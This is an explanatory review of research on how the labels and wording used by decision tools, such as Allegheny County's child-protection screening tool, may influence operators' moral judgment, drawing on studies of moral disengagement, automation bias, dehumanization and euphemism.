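# How Labels and Interface Language in AI Decision Tools Shape Operator Moral Judgment

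## What a decision tool's words can do to the person using it

A decision tool is software that ranks, classifies, summarises or recommends, but leaves the formal decision to a person. That person, the operator, reads the output and then approves, changes or rejects the action. Hospitals, police departments, welfare agencies and armies use decision tools. The people who build and buy them have to choose the words the screen will use for the patient, the suspect or the target, and for what is about to happen to them. A label is any word, category, colour or score that a tool attaches to a person, a place or an act.

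Two bodies of research bear on whether labels change an operator's moral judgment. Since the 1970s, social psychologists have studied how people do harm without feeling bad about it, and language is part of their explanation. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked since at least the early 1990s why operators follow automated advice that is wrong. Either could explain why an operator approved something he or she should have refused, but they describe different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

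### One screen in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a decision tool at its child-protection hotline since August 2016. When someone calls to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county will investigate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the screener takes down the allegation, the "alleged victim" children and the "alleged perpetrator", checks the names against county records, and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or higher and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of the score, and the application preselects "screen-in". If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the default is "screen-out". Supervisors can override either default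 and regularly do.

This is ordinary office language and none of it is sinister, but someone chose each term and could have chosen another. "Alleged" marks the accusation as unproven, while "perpetrator" is a noun from criminal law for a person who may turn out to be a tired parent. "Screen-in" describes the act by where the file goes. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a study of a similar tool elsewhere, describes it more plainly as sending an investigator to the family. "Screen-out" is just as bare, and it can conceal the worse outcome. Grimon and Mills calculate from California records that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

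The county's 2024 paper describes the score as the estimated chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page calls the same score the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Removal and harm overlap, but abuse that nobody reports never reaches a judge, and removal depends partly on what the agency and the court decide. A screener who reads a 19 as "this child is in danger" is weighing something different from one who reads it as "this child may end up in foster care". The department's answers to common questions (2019) mention a thermometer display, which suggests a reading of the family's present state, although the score is a forecast.

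The Allegheny Family Screening Tool marks some calls to be screened in by default, and the name of that mark has changed over time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the tool initially marked the highest-scoring calls "mandatory screen-in", and that a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) calls the mark "auto screen-in" and explains in a footnote that it sets a default that staff are not obliged to follow. "Mandatory" suggests that a rule has decided, "auto" that a machine has, and the current "protocol" that a procedure has; none of them refers to the screener. Yet staff followed the mark in only 61 percent of cases between December 2016 and November 2018, so it would be wrong to assume that operators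 do whatever a label implies. The county changed the rules behind the mark as well as its name, so its records cannot show whether any of the names made a difference.

### How self-reproach fails

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the ways people switch off self-reproach when they do harm. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes how that self-reproach normally works. People monitor what they are doing, judge it against their own standards and the circumstances, and then approve of or censure themselves. Most of the restraint comes before they act, when they foresee the self-censure and hold back.

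Bandura's central claim is that this system works only when something activates it. People have many ways of keeping it inactive without changing their standards. Two people with the same beliefs about cruelty can behave very differently, and so can one person on different days, depending on whether they apply those beliefs to the act at hand.

Bandura distinguishes eight mechanisms that can keep people from reproaching themselves. Each changes how a person sees the act, their own part in it, its consequences, or the victim. The 1996 study measured them by asking 799 schoolchildren near Rome whether they agreed with 32 excuses, four for each mechanism. The table paraphrases one excuse for each. Its last column applies the theory to decision tools and is not part of Bandura's scheme.

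| Mechanism | How it works | A child's version | Can a label do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy end | Fighting is fine if it protects your friends | Rarely alone |
| Euphemistic labelling | A milder name covers the act | Taking a bicycle without asking is "borrowing" | Yes |
| Advantageous comparison | Something worse makes it look small | Breaking things is minor when others beat people up | Rarely alone |
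| Displacement of responsibility | Authority or circumstance answers for it | Children in bad conditions cannot help being aggressive | Yes |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Each person had only a small part | No single child answers for what the gang did | Rarely alone |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | The harm goes unseen or seems slight | Teasing does not really hurt anyone | Yes |
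| Dehumanization | The victim is an animal or a thing | Someone who acted like a "worm" deserves bad treatment | Yes |
| Attribution of blame | The victim brought it on | Careless owners are at fault when thieves take their things | Sometimes |

People can express any of the eight mechanisms of moral disengagement in words, and the label "perpetrator" comes close to one of them, attribution of blame. But only four fit easily into a field on a screen.

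A euphemism replaces a plain term for an act with a milder one. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, gives the example of calling bombing missions "servicing the target", which likens them to a public utility's service. He also describes passive sentences that name no agent, which make an act look like the work of nameless forces. Such sentences are common in software interfaces. The status line "request approved", for example, omits who or what approved the request, though its designers may not have meant to hide anything.

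In Bandura's account, recognising another person as human produces empathy, which makes it hard to mistreat them. A dehumanizing label presents a person as less than human, either as an animal or as an object. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, people punished a group more harshly after hearing its members described in animal terms. Decision tools seldom use such terms and are more likely to present a person as an object, such as a case number, a track or a score. Evidence about insults does not show whether these object labels weaken empathy in the same way.

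Displaced responsibility usually involves a superior who gives the order and takes the blame. Bandura distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. A functionary can be scrupulous about the duty and feel nothing about the effects. A label such as "mandatory" might encourage that, but a screen's layout can do it without any change in wording. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), people overseeing a simulated delivery drone felt less morally responsible for a crash when the system had greyed out every option but one. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The people with a single option made better choices despite feeling less responsible, since the system had removed the wrong options.

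People ignore the harm they cause most easily when it is far away, and Bandura noted in 1999 that computers and lasers had made killing at a distance both precise and impersonal. A tool's wording can add to the distance through abstract framing, which uses general, technical or numerical terms that leave out who is affected and how. The engineer Mary Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that an interface puts between operators and the harm they cause.

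The 1996 study found that children who accepted more excuses also behaved worse, according to the children themselves and their teachers, parents and classmates. The evidence for the effect of wording is weaker. Excuses that recast the act correlated with delinquency at 0.42 and excuses that vilified the victim at 0.39, against about 0.2 for excuses about responsibility or consequences. But the first group combines euphemism with moral justification and comparison, and the children relied on euphemism less than on several other excuses. Bandura and colleagues also concede that researchers in the earlier laboratory experiments had presumed that self-reproach switched off. Those researchers changed the conditions and observed harsher behaviour, but did not measure self-reproach.

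The questionnaire measured how readily children accept excuses, but operators of decision tools get their vocabulary from an employer or vendor and may never have wanted an excuse. Bandura also describes disengagement as gradual. People start with acts they can just about tolerate, and their discomfort fades with repetition. Allegheny's intake office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. If labels work by habituation, a single laboratory session could miss most of the effect.

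### Following the machine is a different failure

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the two errors it produces. An error of commission occurs when the operator acts on a wrong cue from the machine. An error of omission occurs when the operator fails to act because the machine gave no cue, even though other signs called for action.

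Their first example is a 1992 flight-simulator study of an engine fire. Of the pilots given an automated checklist, 75 percent followed its instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning, even though the cockpit instruments showed that it was the wrong one. Of the pilots given a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake. The pilots who followed the automated checklist were wrong about which engine was on fire. The checklist did not make a crash sound milder, and there is no reason to think that these pilots cared less about crashing.

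In a wording effect, the operator has the facts right but minds the harm less. This differs from automation bias, where an Allegheny screener might see "high-risk protocol" and send an investigator without opening the file, in which a doctor has explained the child's bruises. That screener may feel terrible for the family. Another screener might read the whole file, think the visit pointless, and approve it anyway because "screen-in" sounds like clerical work. Both decisions would look the same in the record. Making the file easier to check might help the first screener, but it wouldn't help the second, who has already read it.

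Research on automation bias looks for causes mostly in attention and trust. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and pointed to factors such as expertise, knowledge of AI, how trust develops and how hard the output is to verify. Time matters too, but Jovchevski and colleagues sensibly argue that an operator whose unreasonable workload left no real chance to check may not be showing automation bias, in which case the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

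The two failures overlap in places. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where the operator never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where the operator looks at it and defers to the machine anyway. The strong form is similar to displaced responsibility, since an operator who defers this way may also feel that the decision belongs to the system. Wording can also increase automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite earlier research in which the bias grew when a tool recommended a specific action instead of only supporting the operator's analysis. So if a change in wording makes operators more compliant, that doesn't show that it affected their moral judgment. They may only have taken the firmer wording as a sign that the machine's assessment was more certain.

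Automation bias is also not inevitable. A fault in the Allegheny tool fed it wrong inputs for a time, so some calls received wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners also had the caller's account and the family's records, and evidently used them.

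### Three grades of evidence

Evidence about wording comes in three kinds, which differ in how close they are to a real decision. The kind closest to practice is usually the worst at isolating the effect of a single word, so it is not necessarily the strongest evidence.

Ratings of described acts are the evidence furthest from actual conduct. Participants read about an act and judge how acceptable it is, or say whether they would approve it. Researchers can change one term, keep everything else identical, and recruit many people, so they can safely attribute a difference in ratings to that term. But ratings don't show how people act. Bandura and colleagues complained that psychologists had studied moral thought at the expense of moral conduct because asking people about hypothetical dilemmas is much easier than watching them in real ones.

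Some experiments measure what participants do, such as setting a shock level, accepting or rejecting a recommendation, or choosing an action under time pressure. Random assignment still allows a claim about cause. However, the stakes are usually pretend and the participants are usually amateurs, as Faas and colleagues acknowledge of their own drone task. A single experiment can also mix grades of evidence. Faas and colleagues measured behaviour through the choice of action but felt responsibility through a questionnaire, so their finding about responsibility concerns what people reported.

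Records of real decisions come from professionals working under pressure, with real consequences. They can show whether operators followed a tool or overrode it, and sometimes what happened to the people concerned, but they seldom show why. An agency that installs a tool tends to change its rules, training and staffing in the same period, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cautions that a before-and-after comparison supports a causal conclusion only under strong assumptions. Records show even less about an operator's conscience, since an approval looks the same in a database whether or not the operator agonised over it.

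Randomised field trials can solve part of this problem. Grimon and Mills ran a trial on 4,681 real child-protection referrals, randomising whether a team of social workers could consult a risk score. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 percent among children whose referrals came with access to the score, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to focus more on family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances, so a score does not necessarily make its users lose sight of the people it describes. The trial varied access to the score but not its wording. A trial with the same design could test wording by showing half the teams "high-risk protocol" and the other half "send an investigator to this home", with the same score behind both.

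## Dehumanizing labels, from the 1975 shock experiment to later tests

In 1975, Albert Bandura, B. Underwood and M. E. Fromson published the best-known experiment on dehumanizing labels, *Disinhibition of Aggression Through Diffusion of Responsibility and Dehumanization of Victims*. Participants decided how severely to punish strangers after hearing them described in one of three ways. Since then, most researchers have only asked people what harm they would support.

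### Supervisors, shocks and three descriptions

In his 1999 review, Bandura recounts that the participants worked as a team supervising a group of problem solvers. When the group performed badly, the supervisors could punish it with an electric shock and choose the intensity. They did not know that no one received the shocks. They had ten occasions to punish, so the researchers could see whether the intensity they chose rose or fell.

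Each supervisor heard the problem solvers described in humanizing terms, as animals, or neutrally. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization on Support for Intergroup Violence*, quote the animal version as a "rotten, animalistic bunch". The experiment also varied responsibility for the punishment. Some supervisors set the shock alone, while others set it jointly with their team, so each could attribute most of the harm to the others.

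In the 1975 experiment, supervisors gave stronger shocks to people they had heard described as animals than to people they had heard described in humanizing terms. According to Landry and colleagues, the animal description also produced more aggression than a neutral one, so humanizing language alone does not explain the difference. Teams that decided together punished more harshly than individuals did. Punishment rose steeply when a team decided how to punish people described as animals, while supervisors who were personally responsible for punishing humanized people showed strong restraint. The effect of a label may therefore depend on who is responsible for the decision. Operators usually share that responsibility with a superior and a piece of software, but the experiment did not test whether sharing it with software has the same effect as sharing it with people.

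The experiment also varied whether punishment worked. For some supervisors, shocks consistently improved the group's performance, while for others the group usually kept failing. Supervisors of humanized people were unwilling to be harsh even when shocks worked and were the only means available. Those supervising dehumanized people escalated sharply when the shocks were failing. Bandura argued that they took each failure as further proof that the group deserved the shocks. If he is right, a label heard once at the start can change how people interpret what happens afterwards.

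The researchers also recorded how supervisors talked about the punishment. Those who were personally responsible for punishing humanized people rarely made excuses, and all of them disavowed punishment. Those who jointly punished dehumanized people often justified it and seldom condemned it, and the supervisors who made excuses also gave harsher shocks. These remarks are the experiment's closest measure of moral disengagement itself, but they are weak evidence about cause, because a person may choose a shock for some other reason and then make excuses for it.

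Few researchers have run similar experiments since. Landry and colleagues describe the experimental work that induces dehumanization as scant, and note that researchers may hesitate to instill dehumanizing or violent attitudes in unsuspecting people. Webber (2014), who thought the earlier findings left the causal claim in doubt, used a bug-killing task and varied how human the insects seemed. This avoids the ethical problem, but an insect is a poor substitute for a patient or a suspect. Researchers in this field therefore rely on the 1975 result more than they should rely on a single experiment.

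### Was it the animal or the insult?

"Rotten" is an ordinary insult that people use without doubting that the target is human. Landry and colleagues criticise the 1975 study on these grounds. The description presumably made supervisors dislike the group as well as dehumanize it. The 1975 researchers did not account for dislike, which alone might have produced the stronger shocks.

The psychologist Harriet Over (2019) extends this doubt to the whole field in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*. She argues that people who call their victims vermin seldom believe it. Propagandists mix nonhuman labels with ones that apply only to people. A 1939 Nazi tract calls Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. Perpetrators humiliate their victims and force them to watch others die, which would be pointless if they thought the victims were rats. She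 also argues that being seen as less than fully human doesn't always put someone in danger. Parents adore their babies, even though babies lack refinement and maturity. In Britain, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals receives substantially more in donations than Shelter, the best-known charity for homeless people.

Over proposes instead that an animal term is an unusually efficient insult. "Louse" conveys that a group is a threat, as "enemy" does, but also that its members are contaminating, low in status and all alike. Animal terms can also suggest how to treat the group, since people put oxen to work and exterminate cockroaches. On this account, the words still do damage, but by making people despise or fear the target, which many purely human words can also do.

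The disagreement affects which words interface designers should avoid. If animal terms are especially harmful, designers can leave them out, and most already do. If the harm comes from contempt, then "criminal", "enemy" or Allegheny County's "perpetrator" may be as harmful as any animal name. A check for dehumanizing vocabulary would miss all three, because they apply only to human beings, and it would also miss much of the disparaging language that doctors write in patients' charts.

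Researchers who had built the theory objected. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, said Over was attacking an "unrecognizable straw man" and accused her of ignoring much of the evidence. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, were milder, finding her suggestions for research useful but her objections exaggerated. To settle whether dislike explains the results, researchers need studies that measure dislike and dehumanization separately and well, rather than more argument about what the theory claims.

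### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Another objection is that dehumanization exists but explains only some kinds of violence. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, distinguish instrumental violence, where the perpetrator hurts someone only to get something else, from moral violence, where the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves it. Someone who wants to punish needs a victim who can suffer, understand why and be blamed, so dehumanizing the victim would defeat the purpose.

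Rai and colleagues avoided the problem of insults by defining dehumanization narrowly, as a failure to see another person's mind. They asked how far people thought the victims could plan, feel pain, love and hate. In a survey of 187 people, those who saw less of these capacities in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them (a correlation of −0.39). For murderers and enemy soldiers, seeing less of these capacities was unrelated to approval of killing them (−0.01). However, half of the cases about using victims involved animals, which makes the comparison less clear as evidence about denying people's humanity.

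Their next survey, of 101 people, is easier to interpret because the policy stayed the same. Some participants considered drone strikes that killed Islamic State terrorists, and others considered strikes that caused collateral damage to Iraqi civilians. Participants who saw the civilians as less human approved of the strikes more (−0.34), but approval did not depend reliably on how human participants thought the terrorists were (0.11). The civilian case is closer to what many operators face, because they have nothing against the person who will suffer and the harm is a side effect of pursuing another goal.

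Surveys cannot show which came first, so Rai and colleagues then varied how the victim was described. They asked 363 people to imagine anonymously breaking a strange man's thumb, either for $2 million or because the man had recruited poor young women into prostitution. For half, the stranger was John, 29, with brown hair and brown eyes, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure; for the rest, he was simply a "man". When the motive was money, willingness on a seven-point scale was 4.64 for the "man" and 3.90 for John, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. When the motive was punishment, the scores were 4.04 and 4.13, no real difference.

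The test of whether the description mattered more for money than for punishment fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.086). The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a bare description makes people more willing to do harm for gain, but weaker evidence that descriptions make no difference when people want to punish.

In two further experiments, Rai and colleagues tested the reverse effect, of harm on dehumanization, by having people imagine pricking a stranger's finger with a pin. Those who imagined doing it for $10 then rated the stranger as less human than people who imagined no harm did (3.91 against 4.46 on a five-point scale). Those who imagined punishing a cruel stranger did not rate the stranger as less human. When the cruel stranger was asleep, and so seemed to have less of a mind to begin with, imagining the punishment made people rate the stranger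 as more human. This research shows that contemplating a punishment can lead people to see more of a mind in the person they would punish, which is close to the reverse of what Over cites it for, that reflecting on a victim's mind increases moral violence.

Dehumanization may therefore result from harmful work as well as cause it. An operator who processes distressing cases all day might come to see the people in them as less human, regardless of the labels on the screen. A researcher who found that attitude among experienced staff could easily wrongly attribute it to the labels.

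### The 2025 reply

Landry and colleagues tested whether dehumanization predicts support for violence after accounting for dislike. Unlike Rai and colleagues, they define dehumanization as the explicit denial that someone is fully human. In the most common measure, people see a drawing of human evolution, from an ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and say where a group belongs on it.

Landry and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 120 studies of 128,022 people. Support for violence correlated at 0.35 with dehumanization and at 0.16 with dislike. When they entered both into one model, support was 0.30 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of dehumanization, with dislike held constant. The equivalent figure for dislike was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

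That comparison exaggerates dehumanization's advantage over dislike as a predictor of support for violence, as Landry and colleagues largely acknowledge. Most of the dislike measures recorded general negative feeling, such as how cold people felt towards a group, which correlates with support for violence at only 0.09. The correlation was 0.25 for intense emotions such as anger and 0.33 for prejudiced attitudes, the latter almost as high as for dehumanization. Nearly all the data came from the United States, Britain and Germany. The team also produced 41 of the 88 records in the analysis, although the results held when it removed its own unpublished data.

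Landry and colleagues used much tougher measures of dislike in seven new surveys of 3,773 people in the United States, Russia and Ukraine, Israel and the Palestinian diaspora, and India. They measured contempt, anger, disgust and hatred, along with beliefs that the other group was immoral or stupid. Depending on the sample, they also asked about support for executing prisoners, bombing cities or killing everyone on the other side. Dehumanization still predicted support for violence in every sample, with coefficients from 0.14 among Indian Hindus to 0.40 among Ukrainians. It was a significantly stronger predictor than the alternative measure in 69 percent of the comparisons and no weaker in the rest.

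The researchers also tested Over's doubt by asking participants whether they meant their ratings literally. They asked everyone outside the Palestinian sample who had placed the other group at 70 or below on a 100-point version of the evolution scale. Of those 1,180 people, 59 percent said that in some sense they truly believed the group was less than human, and the rest said they were expressing some other attitude. At equal levels of measured dislike and dehumanization, those who said they believed this supported violence by 0.41 points more on a seven-point scale. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such language is always metaphor, though people who already support a massacre might also insist that they mean their insults literally.

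The surveys also conflict with a simple reading of Rai and colleagues. People want to punish terrorists, paedophiles and invading soldiers, and dehumanization predicted support for killing them. Landry and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to definitions. A person can credit an enemy with plans, pain and hatred, which counts as fully human on Rai's measure, and still rank that enemy below humanity on the evolution scale. Landry and colleagues also suggest that blatant dehumanization may do more than switch off self-reproach. If people see an enemy as depraved by nature and beyond change, killing can start to look necessary, which would give them a moral motive for it.

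### What the experiment varied

For their causal test, Landry and colleagues recruited Americans and tried to reduce dehumanization, which meant they did not have to induce it. Of the 753 participants, 341 saw a news article and video testimony about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders and regretted invading Ukraine. The other 412 saw neither. Everyone rated the soldiers on the dehumanization and dislike measures, then said how much they supported Ukrainian war crimes against them, such as executing prisoners.

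The material reduced dehumanization by 0.48 standard deviations and support for war crimes by 0.40. Because participants were randomly assigned, both effects can be treated as causal. But the material also reduced every measure of dislike. To separate the role of dehumanization from that of dislike, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate attitudes. The path through dehumanization was the largest, at −0.24 in standardised units, and was significantly stronger than the path through any form of dislike. Smaller shares of the effect passed through intense negative emotions and beliefs about the soldiers' intelligence. A factor analysis, which sorts questions by how people's answers cluster, also placed the dehumanization questions in a group of their own.

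The mediation step remains correlational, because Landry and colleagues randomised who saw the soldiers' testimony but not how human each participant thought the soldiers were. Some other change could have affected both that perception and support for violence. One candidate is the information in the testimony, since a viewer who learns that some soldiers refused to advance has a new reason to think that prisoners don't deserve execution, however human the viewer thinks they are. Landry and colleagues acknowledge that a third variable is possible and that supporting violence is different from committing it.

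This experiment's larger limitation for decision tools is that it used a story, with faces and voices, rather than a label. The comparison group received nothing. The results make it more plausible that seeing people as less than human has consequences of its own, but they do not show whether a word in a field on a screen can produce that perception. The 1975 experiment is still the more direct evidence on that question, although its wording was confounded.

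### Case numbers are not insults

Nearly all of this concerns dehumanizing people as animals. *Attribution of undesirable character traits* (Brennan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the psychologist Nick Haslam's distinction between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization. Animalistic dehumanization means thinking people have less civility, refinement, rationality, moral sensibility and maturity, while mechanistic dehumanization means thinking they have less warmth, emotional responsiveness, openness, agency and depth. The paper's own results, as Over would expect, point to the undesirable traits people attribute to others rather than the human traits they deny them.

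Over thinks the two lists depend partly on the questions Haslam and his colleagues asked. They asked people which traits separate humans from other species and which are characteristic of humans. If they had asked how humans differ from angels, Over suggests, people would have listed greed, spite and laziness. The lists still help distinguish the complaint that official language degrades people from the complaint that it treats them as things.

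Researchers have studied mechanistic dehumanization much less than the animalistic kind, although software is more likely to use it. Landry and colleagues note that most research on blatant dehumanization deals with comparisons to animals. In a thesis on murder trials, Bettis pointed out that nobody had examined how animalistic and mechanistic descriptions affect the treatment of a defendant. Bettis therefore randomly assigned people to read the same closing statement with animal terms, machine terms or neither. This design isolates the effect of the wording far better than the 1975 experiment's label, "rotten, animalistic bunch", did.

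Even the mechanistic category fits software imperfectly. A lawyer who calls a defendant a cold machine is making a hostile claim about the defendant's character, while a case number leaves the person out entirely. Designers might therefore learn as little about the effects of case numbers from evidence on comparisons to robots as from evidence on comparisons to rats.

Rai and colleagues' thumb experiment comes closest to this omission. Participants were more willing to hurt a "man" for money than to hurt John, who had a name, an age and a personality. The description of the "man" left out these details but contained no insults or comparisons. A screen entry that reads "adult male" omits similar details. But John's description supplied several facts at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered, or whether a name alone would have helped. The participants were also imagining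 a crime that would make them rich, whereas an operator is doing a salaried job.

Older obedience research is consistent with this, although it concerned what people could see and hear more than what they read. Bandura cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram's finding that fewer people obeyed orders to give shocks as the victim's pain became more evident and personal. Bandura also cites work in which a strong sense of responsibility did little to restrain people who could not see the harm they caused. If the same holds for text, adding a supervisor's signature to a screen full of case numbers would not make up for the missing information about the people affected.

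Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial showed that people can use numbers without being blinded by them, but the social workers in it read the risk score alongside the rest of the referral. An operator who sees only a number and a category is closer to the position of the people who read about a "man".

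## Softened names for harmful acts

A tool can describe a person fully and still use a mild name for the harm about to be done to them. Euphemisms are easier to study in experiments than dehumanization, because researchers can swap one term for another without teaching anyone to despise a group. But most experiments on euphemisms only ask readers to rate an act that someone else committed.

### "Slaughterhouse" and "meat processing plant"

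In *Controlling the narrative*, a study of 1,906 US residents, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) wrote short statements about what someone had done, using either an agreeable or a disagreeable term in each. Emily, for example, worked at a "meat processing plant" or at a "slaughterhouse". Other pairs were "enhanced interrogation" and "torture", and "neutralizing" and "killing".

Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, describes four studies. In the first two, participants rated how much they agreed with an action, how true and how deceptive the statement describing it was, and whether the statement was, strictly speaking, a lie. Those who read the agreeable term judged the action more favourably. Participants also judged both wordings largely truthful and easily told them apart from lies.

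They had good reason to, since a slaughterhouse does process meat and the sentence about Emily is true under either name. In the third study, participants rated speakers who used either wording as much more moral and trustworthy than liars. Walker told Kara-Yakoubian that avoiding false claims may give a speaker "plausible deniability of dishonesty". A soft label in software would be hard to catch for the same reason. It would pass an accuracy check, and an operator who doesn't feel misled has little reason to look for what the label left out.

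### Which of the two words matters

Walker and colleagues compared a pleasant term with an unpleasant one, so the difference in readers' responses could come from the pleasant term soothing them or the unpleasant one alarming them.

Ohio University psychologists Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski ran five experiments with 3,179 people in all, including one nationally representative sample of 1,050 (Ohio University, 2019). Everyone in the first four experiments read the same description of how interrogators had treated terrorism suspects, under a headline that called it either "torture" or "enhanced interrogation". Readers of the "torture" version supported the practices less, thought them more severe, felt more distress and were more willing to sign a petition against them. Both liberals and conservatives reacted this way.

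The fifth experiment added two names, "interrogation" and "harsh interrogation", which produced about the same reactions as "enhanced interrogation". If the word "enhanced" had softened readers' judgments, plain "interrogation" should have drawn more criticism, and "harsh interrogation" more still. It seems that readers were reacting to the word "torture", and that any other name was enough to avoid that reaction.

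Searching an interface for euphemisms can miss softened names such as "interrogation," a standard word that no style guide would flag. Designers can remove the plain term simply to tidy a screen, but the effect on readers may be the same as if they had meant to hide something.

Different words for the same act can make it seem more or less acceptable by degrees. Pacific Standard's *Euphemisms Affect Parents' Attitudes Toward Corporal Punishment* reports a survey in which 672 adults read about a mother paddling her five-year-old son. They found her action most acceptable when the text called it "spanking" and least acceptable when it called it "beating", with "swatting", "hitting" and "slapping" in between. Some softened terms lead to more negative judgments. In a 2016 study by Gernsbacher and colleagues, people viewed disabled individuals more negatively when they were described as having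 "special needs" than when the description named a disability.

### Bribery, fraud and a polluted river

Later experiments moved from war and politics to offences that an auditor or compliance officer might handle. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports a series on bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants. Euphemistic labels made the offences seem less severe than plain ones did, which made participants less keen to punish the offenders. When the researchers openly translated the euphemism back into the plain term, participants adjusted their judgments, but not enough to remove the effect.

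Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021), in *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'*, tested corporate language on 680 people in France. Half read about six good corporate actions and half about six bad ones. Within each half, 170 people read plain wording and 170 read euphemisms. Participants rated each action from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and said whether they would sign a petition about it. The table gives the results for the bad actions, with the figure for plain wording first in each pair.

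| Plain version | Softened version | Ethical rating | Would sign a petition against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted a river | "Discharged effluents" in it | 1.18, 1.08 | 84%, 84% |
| Spread sewage sludge on farmland | Spread "biosolids" | 2.35, 3.18 | 48%, 35% |
| Fired several employees | "Invited" them to continue their careers elsewhere | 3.52, 4.71 | 11%, 6% |
| Paid officials a bribe | Paid a "soft commission" | 1.56, 2.00 | 53%, 50% |
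| Signed with a supplier that employs young children | Supplier hires "young employees under the legal working age" | 1.18, 1.76 | 80%, 65% |
| Used harassment to make staff resign without compensation | Increased "professional constraints", leading to "voluntary termination" | 1.11, 3.00 | 81%, 28% |

Readers judged five of the six actions less unethical when the wording was softened. The exception was polluting a river, which they judged slightly more harshly when it was described as "discharged effluents" rather than "polluted". The gap is a tenth of a point, and it was only marginally significant once Farrow and colleagues controlled for people's backgrounds and attitudes, so it probably deserves little weight. Still, it suggests that technical wording doesn't automatically make an act seem less wrong.

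The harassment result is by far the largest, but also the least convincing as evidence about wording. In the plain version, the company deliberately harassed people to avoid paying them. The softened version leaves out both the intention and the motive, and readers could reasonably have concluded that the company had done something else. Farrow and colleagues wanted pairs that overlapped substantially in meaning. "Sludge" and "biosolids" come closer to that, and the shift for that pair was 0.83 points.

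Grander wording also raised the ratings of good actions, but several of the grander versions added a claim, such as that the company "goes beyond regulations". Euphemisms generally worked just as well on people who think companies are hypocrites, contrary to what Farrow and colleagues expected, so general suspicion of whoever chose the words may be poor protection.

Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, kept the rest of the text fixed more strictly, changing only the critical wording, for instance from lying about something to concealing it. Their 38 participants read 120 two-sentence stories in Russian, one word at a time, and rated how serious the violation was from 0 to 5. Ratings averaged 4.09 for the plain versions, 3.61 for the softened versions, and 0.74 for versions with no violation. The softer wording therefore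 reduced the gap between the violation and no-violation ratings by about a seventh, but readers still clearly saw a violation.

The researchers also recorded brain activity, though those results are less firm than the ratings. The wording made no reliable difference around 400 milliseconds, when a word that doesn't fit its context usually produces a response. At about 500 to 700 milliseconds, plain terms produced a larger response than soft ones. Gorodnicheva and colleagues interpret this as a sign that readers re-evaluate an event less when its name is mild. But innocent words also produced a larger late response than euphemisms did, which is odd if the response tracks moral re-evaluation. The researchers suggest that innocent stories stood out because most of the others described violations.

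### Why detail weakens the effect

In their fourth study, Walker and colleagues gave some participants facts about the event along with the loaded term. This reduced the effect of word choice but did not eliminate it. In *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, a thesis covering eight experiments and 4,828 people, Walker (2023) concludes more generally that wording persuades most when details are lacking.

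Ambiguity is the likely reason. "Neutralizing" a man could mean arresting him or killing him, so a reader given no other details has to judge some blend of the two. Learning that soldiers shot him removes the ambiguity. Farrow and colleagues similarly note that a euphemism and its plain equivalent often overlap only partly in meaning. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Loftus and Palmer, in which people's estimates of a car's speed depended on whether the question used a verb such as "hit" or "smashed". The wording changed what people believed had happened, before any moral question came up.

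A reader who sees a softened term may picture a milder act than the one it refers to, or may picture the right act but object to it less. Only the second response is moral disengagement. The first is closer to a misunderstanding, which more information should correct.

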